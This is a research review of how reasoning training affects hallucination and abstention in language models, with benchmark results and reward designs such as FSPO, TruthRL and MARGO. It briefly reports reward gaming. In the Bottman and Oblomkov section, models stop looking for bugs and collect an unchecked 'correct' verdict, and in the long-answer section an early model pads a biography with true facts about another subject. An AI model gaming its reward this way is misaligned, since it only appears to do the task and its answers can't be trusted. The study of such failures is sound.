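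Merely turning reasoning on had a much smaller effect. The table converts the reported rates for Qwen3 into counts out of 296 requests.

| Model | No tool, off | No tool, on | Unsuitable tool, off | Unsuitable tool, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 16 | 107 | 168 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 26 | 138 | 150 |

All four counts went up, but only the increase from 107 to 168 is clearly too large to be due to chance. The prompt may have contributed to that increase. In the test with an unsuitable tool, the instructions for reasoning models told them to think first and then call functions, even though they should have called none.

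When no tools were available, both Qwen3 models hallucinated in fewer than 10% of cases, even with reasoning on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without reasoning training, did so in 35%. Full training that includes reasoning can evidently make a model less likely to invent tools than its predecessor.

The researchers tried two remedies on the model that hallucinated in 90.2% of cases. Instructing it not to use tools that the prompt hadn't provided lowered the rate to 87.5%. Preference training that favored honest admissions lowered it to 55.8% but also cut the model's score on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing these hallucinations unavoidably makes a model less useful. Two attempts to repair one already trained model are weak evidence that the loss is unavoidable, and Shi and colleagues found a much smaller loss on mathematics problems when they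 included unanswerable ones in the training itself. Researchers have also rewarded abstention directly, as the next section describes.

### Questions about things that don't exist

*PhantomBench* tests models on 62,411 invented names, including terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Battle for Wagner". Its software creates the names by recombining parts of real ones, then discards any that appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses in which the model doesn't abstain. The table gives the rates for a sample of invented terms, grouped by what the question asked.

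| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |

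The two reasoning models, the distilled Qwen and gpt-oss, have higher rates because of the questions that assume the thing exists. But the worst model in the table is Gemma 3, which doesn't reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary model listed separately in the benchmark, always reasons, yet it did better on those questions than the distilled Qwen and gpt-oss.

These are all finished models, and none was tested against a matching version without reasoning training. The tests left out the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from which DeepSeek made its distilled version, and gpt-oss has no public version from before its reasoning training. Size also matters, since Qwen3-32B hallucinated more than Qwen3-14B. Some low rates reflect general caution, because Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also abstained more often than other models when asked about things that do exist. A larger reasoning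 budget didn't raise the rates for gpt-oss.

*PhantomBench* therefore adds little to the case that reasoning training is the cause. That case rests on experiments with a fixed starting model: the mathematics training by Shi and colleagues, the last stage of Tülu 3, and the training runs by Yin and colleagues. In all of them, models became more likely to answer or act after training on tasks they could complete, where declining earned no reward. The mixed training shows that changing the problems and rewards can reverse the effect while the model still learns to reason. There is thus fairly good evidence that a common training recipe makes small open models answer unanswerable questions, but much weaker evidence that reasoning itself does.

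### Turning reasoning on in newer models

Several studies from 2026 keep a model's parameters fixed and change only whether it reasons. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about features added to the documentation of the video game Minecraft after a March 2025 cutoff, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. A model that has never encountered this item should say that it doesn't know.

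When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning lowered the share of such admissions by an average of 14 percentage points across 13 models. The drop was statistically significant in eight models, and no model showed a significant rise. The largest drop was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 45.0% to 6.7%. On 700 questions about older features, reasoning raised the share of questions that the same model attempted from 69.9% to 95.9%, and its accuracy from 23.8% to 38.5%. It had shown the same readiness to answer on SimpleQA.

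In many cases where models stopped admitting they didn't know, they instead denied that the item or feature existed. In a version of the test that did supply documents, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures, because a model can't know what the game has added since its training. They also report that their finding about reasoning changes if these denials count as abstentions. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, so a model could reasonably have assumed the question was about the version it knew.

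The effect became mixed when the models received five passages from an older copy of the game's wiki. Reasoning raised the share of admissions in five of the six Qwen3 models and left the sixth almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 35.0% to 63.4%. It fell in all seven other models, including the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

Two other studies are consistent with the results without documents. *UtilityBench* (2026) reports that reasoning made four models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at refusing questions they should refuse, so their overall usefulness didn't consistently improve. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen models abstained slightly less on medical questions with reasoning on.

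The clearest contrary result comes from *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), which used a physics simulator to make pairs of video clips. One clip shows how the scene ends, and in the other a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early. The benchmark also included questions that no clip could answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable cases with reasoning on and 34% with it off, and it wrongly abstained on fewer than 2% of the answerable ones in either mode. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the same model for questions about Minecraft, making it much less likely to abstain when it didn't know the answer.

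Qwen3-VL, which comes in separately trained reasoning and ordinary versions, showed the opposite pattern on the videos. The reasoning version abstained on 29% of the unanswerable cases and the ordinary one on 38%. But when the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the reasoning version abstained more often, on 74% compared with 66%. GPT-5 rarely abstained at any setting without this instruction. Its rate was 12% without reasoning and 10% at high effort, and the instruction raised these to 66% and 57%.

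In *HalluWorld*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 handled questions that tested for uncertainty about equally well with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning reduced their errors about what a scene contained, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. But it increased Opus's errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%, with a similar increase for Sonnet. *HalluWorld* suggests that a model can work out what a scene contains by rereading carefully, while predicting what happens next gives it more opportunities to make up plausible steps.

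## Rewards that train factual reliability along with reasoning

Mixing unanswerable problems into training made models decline to answer far more often, and they still learned mathematics. Other researchers have kept ordinary questions and changed what they reward. Nearly all of them use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. It compares several attempts at each problem.

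A model trained with a new reward can make fewer false claims because it answers more questions correctly, declines more often, or leaves out doubtful details. These changes affect users very differently, and few of the papers measure all three.

### Checking each sentence against evidence

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) first compared six reasoning models with six counterparts that don't reason before answering, and the reasoning models hallucinated more on all three benchmarks, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval. TruthfulQA and its Chinese equivalent, HalluQA, contain questions that invite common misconceptions, and a language model judges whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval, the model being tested picks the correct answer from two options. The table shows truthful or correct answers for two of the six pairs, and for GPT-4o and o1, which were not among the twelve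 but appear in the paper's later results.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

The distilled model scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score 50%, so it must have favored the false answers or often failed to give a usable one. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so even these results don't show that reasoning models always hallucinate more.

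Li and Ng then read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. Most of the errors came from a wrong reasoning step. In others, R1 reasoned correctly but gave an answer that didn't match its reasoning, or found the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Li and Ng suspected that outcome rewards were responsible, because such rewards ignore the reasoning steps, and gave three theoretical arguments for this.

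The first concerns noisy updates. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and learns only from correct attempts, the standard deviation of its update size is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) times the mean. This ratio is 1 when *p* is 50% and about 10 when *p* is 1%. (The variance itself shrinks as *p* approaches zero, but more slowly than the square of the mean. This contradicts the theorem as stated, in which the variance becomes extremely high.) When *p* is 1% and the model makes eight attempts per question, all eight fail about 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them.

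The second argument is that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones, and varied answers include more false ones. Successful training would require this variety, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) cites work on "entropy collapse", in which a model's responses become less varied during reinforcement learning.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer always receives zero reward, so training gives it no signal to change. This explains why training may fail to remove a confident error, but not why it would create one.

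Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), rewards the reasoning as well as the final answer. It splits each reasoning trace into sentences, and a checking model compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward for a response is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

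FSPO then adjusts the advantage that GRPO calculates for each response. If a response has an advantage of −0.6, ordinary GRPO makes all its tokens less probable. FSPO instead gives the tokens in supported sentences +0.6, so that training doesn't make a true statement less probable merely because the final answer was wrong. When a response has a positive advantage, FSPO makes it negative for the tokens in contradicted sentences.

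The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions with evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems, for which only the final answer counted.

| Starting model | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% → 75.5% | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6% → 74.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% |
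| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 33.1% → 68.3% | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% |

Scores in mathematics and factuality therefore rose together. FSPO beat the fairest baseline, Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same mixture with only an outcome reward, on both MATH-500 and HaluEval. Adding the sentence scores to the reward without reversing any signs also did worse than FSPO. Using 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 reduced the gain in mathematics.

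Li and Ng didn't measure abstention. On HaluEval the model has to choose an answer, so it can't have scored 83% by declining. But TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal answer as truthful, so some of the improvement there may come from caution. Two thousand questions are also too few to teach a model many new facts.

FSPO needs evidence for each training question, and *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticizes existing methods for this dependence on outside knowledge. Another weakness is that one sentence can contain both a true and a false claim. *FARCA* (2026) assigns credit to units smaller than a whole reasoning step. With a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, it averaged 1.75 percentage points higher than FaithRL, the best earlier method in the comparison, on four hallucination tests. It also had the best mathematics results.

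### Precision, detail and relevance in long answers

A biography has no single correct answer to check. Chen and colleagues, who had found lower precision in existing reasoning models, designed a reward for such responses. If a response makes *T* claims and a search supports *F* of them, it earns

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *F*) + μ · *B*,

where *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. A response in the wrong format earns −1.

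Rewarding precision alone would favor a biography with a single safe claim. Adding 1 to *T* stops such a biography from earning full marks, but ten safe claims still beat 45 supported claims out of 50 unless detail counts for enough:

| Response | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10 claims, all supported | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 50 claims, 45 supported | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

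A model can earn high rewards for both precision and detail by stating correct facts about a different subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent such answers.

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering. They trained it to imitate its own most precise responses, including reasoning, to 3,000 prompts, and then trained it with GRPO on 4,000 more. The table gives averages over six test sets. Helpfulness is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

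| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

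The model trained for precision alone made more supported claims than before, but its answers became less relevant. Imitation without reinforcement learning cut detail to 17.5 supported claims. Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model, so it had no explicit reward for detail.

That model made 5.5 more supported claims per response and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones, so it didn't improve just by saying less. It may not have learned new facts, because it could have improved by including the facts in which it had the most confidence. The main experiments don't compare it with a model trained on the same reward to answer directly, so they can't show how much the reasoning contributed. They also don't test mathematics. Automatic checkers produced all the factuality scores.

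*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in the response and 0 otherwise. The method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original token probabilities, to stop it from losing correct answers it already gives.

### Scoring an abstention above an error

For short questions, the reward can score abstentions separately from wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a two-way reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with a three-way reward that gives 0 for "I don't know". AA-Omniscience uses the same three-way scoring. Under either reward, a model that answers with a probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1.

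| Chance of being right | Answering | Abstaining, two-way | Abstaining, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | −1 | 0 |

A guess is therefore never worse than an abstention under the two-way reward, but pays only above 50% under the three-way reward.

GRPO applies this without an estimate of *p*. Suppose that of eight attempts at a question, one is correct, three are abstentions and four are wrong. With the two-way reward, abstentions and errors both get an advantage of −0.38. With the three-way reward, abstentions get +0.54 and errors −0.90, so the model learns to decline this question more often. If five attempts are correct, two are abstentions and one is wrong, abstentions get −0.71 and the model learns to answer. Abstentions have a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones.

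The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. All the models reasoned before answering. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Documents | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
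| No | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the three-way reward reduced errors entirely through abstention, since correct answers fell slightly. But the model chose fairly well which questions to decline, and the answers it did give were right 60% of the time, up from 38% before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more correct answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. With documents, the three-way reward also increased Llama's correct answers, although the two-way reward increased them more.

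The method preserved mathematical ability on GSM8K, the one math test reported. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and the model declined to answer 2.7% of the problems. Also rewarding the quality of the reasoning did not further improve the final answers.

The three-way reward depends on an accurate grader. When a simple rule-based check replaced the language model that judged answers, the trained model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A strict check rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering earns less reward on average than declining.

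### Setting the price of an abstention

The reward for abstaining can also be set above or below zero. If it is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward only when *p* exceeds (1 + *a*)/2, which is 25% for *a* = −0.5 and 75% for *a* = 0.5. On CRAG with documents, a model trained with *a* = −0.5 declined 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong, while one trained with *a* = 0.5 declined 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that zero is the best choice, but their main score also gives an abstention zero, so it favors a model trained that way. A hospital might well prefer the model trained with 0.5 because it gives fewer wrong answers.

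*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also notes that each fixed penalty produces only one trade-off between errors and abstentions, so a user who wants a different trade-off generally has to retrain the model or pick another. The paper trains with explicit confidence targets instead.

Other methods vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. *CalibraRL* (2026) gives a smaller reward for abstaining when the model's other attempts at the same question are mostly right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search the web, bases the reward on how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and adds a penalty to keep the agent from declining every question. *REIN* (2026) rewards abstention when none of the sampled attempts is correct, and has the model review its reasoning before it answers. On mathematics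 and common-sense tests, REIN's measure of hallucination fell by 58% to 72%, while the models still answered 86% to 91% of questions. Accuracy on the questions they attempted also rose, so abstention can't account for all of the improvement.

There is a danger that the model learns to decline every question, because GRPO can't easily undo this. If the model abstains on all eight attempts at a question, every advantage is zero, so it gets no signal to try answering again.

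Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when rewarding abstentions leads a model to stop answering. If a correct answer earns a reward of *r*, an abstention earns *b* and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model that is right with probability *p* should keep answering as long as *pr* > *b*. A small Qwen model answered 70.1% of its school mathematics problems correctly before training, so with *r* = 1, abstentions should take over once their reward exceeds about 0.70. In every run where answering had the higher expected reward at the start, the model still answered more than 20% of problems at the end.

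The same rule held when models had to say whether a program contained a bug. Models were rewarded for finding an input that exposed a bug, but also for calling a program correct, without any check that it was. When the reward for this unchecked verdict was too high, models stopped looking for bugs. When the reward for finding bugs was three times the break-even amount, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In logic puzzles, some runs slightly below the threshold recovered because the models improved before they defaulted to the easy verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest rewarding real attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved.

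A model can also report its uncertainty without declining. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and earns

*y* − (*c* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answer has a 40% chance of being right. Claiming certainty earns −0.2 on average, claiming no confidence earns 0, and reporting 40% earns 0.16, which is the maximum. An honest report earns *p*² on average, so the model still gains from being right more often. This training improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. The model still answers every question, though, so users have to decide which answers to ignore.

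### Training with both reasoning and direct answers

Reasoning can also replace a correct direct answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, found that turning reasoning on corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers on TriviaQA and changed 7.5% from right to wrong. In one case, a model answering directly said that Australia administers Christmas Island, but after reasoning it said the United Kingdom does. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model can give different answers when sampled twice in the same mode.

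Their method, MARGO, samples six attempts with reasoning and two without for each question, and compares all eight in one group. If a share α of the attempts uses reasoning, the advantage of a reasoning attempt with reward *R* is proportional to

(*R* − *m*<sub>on</sub>) + (1 − α)(*m*<sub>on</sub> − *m*<sub>off</sub>),

where *m*<sub>on</sub> and *m*<sub>off</sub> are the average rewards with reasoning on and off. Suppose both direct answers are right, but only two of the six reasoning attempts are. A wrong reasoning attempt then has an advantage of −1, compared with −0.71 in a group made up only of reasoning attempts in the same proportions.

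The researchers trained on about 5,700 TriviaQA questions for which one mode had done much better than the other. The table gives average accuracy with reasoning on, across six sets of factual questions and across three mathematics competitions.

| Version | Qwen3-4B, factual | Qwen3-8B, factual | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8% | 27.6% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
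| GRPO with reasoning attempts only | 23.3% | 27.9% | – | – |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% | 78.5% | 80.7% |

MARGO preserved mathematical ability and beat ordinary GRPO on the same data. The choice of questions also mattered, since Qwen3-4B hardly improved when they were chosen at random.

The formula explains less of the improvement than it seems to. The prompt determines whether the model reasons, and the second term is the same for every reasoning attempt at a question, so on average it doesn't change which of those attempts the training favors. The improvement may come from practice at direct answers, which use the same parameters, or from groups in which every reasoning attempt fails and the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO. Training a version on both kinds of attempt in separate groups would help test these explanations.

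The claim that MARGO reduces hallucination also has a problem. MARGO's reward gives −1 for both errors and abstentions, like the two-way reward that eliminated abstention in Llama. The tests also count abstentions as wrong. Accuracy went up, but some of the increase could come from guesses on questions the models would previously have declined, and wrong answers could have increased too.

### Practice at recalling facts

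Ma and Hewitt suspected that reasoning models get too little practice at recalling facts, so they trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with a reward for correct answers. They did not check the reasoning or reward abstention. An exact match earned 1, and a longer response containing the answer earned 0.5. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate the original model's successful traces.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
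|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

These scores count an answer as correct even if its wording differs from the reference answer. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, largely because the model learned to answer in the expected form. Accuracy on the MATH test also rose, from 80.9% to 83.9%, so training on trivia didn't harm the model's math performance.

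The reasoning traces grew only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, and the reasoning didn't look better. The model had claimed before training that Canada had never had a woman prime minister, but afterwards it named Kim Campbell almost at once. Ma and Hewitt note that the trained model sometimes seems to just guess more accurately. Better access to stored facts would explain the gains on datasets it hadn't trained on. However, the study doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so it can't show whether the model also guesses more often.

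### What the leading laboratories disclose

Meta has published more detail than most, since its researchers worked on both TruthRL and the reward for long answers. TruthRL training reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% on average over the four question sets. GPT-5 got more questions wrong (28.3%) but also more right, about 65% compared with about 51% for the trained Llama. Llama's error rate was lower because it declined more questions.

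In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes alignment improvements to changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Outsiders can't tell from that description whether the grading penalizes a wrong answer more than an abstention, or how much such a penalty contributed to Astra's lower rate of factual errors.
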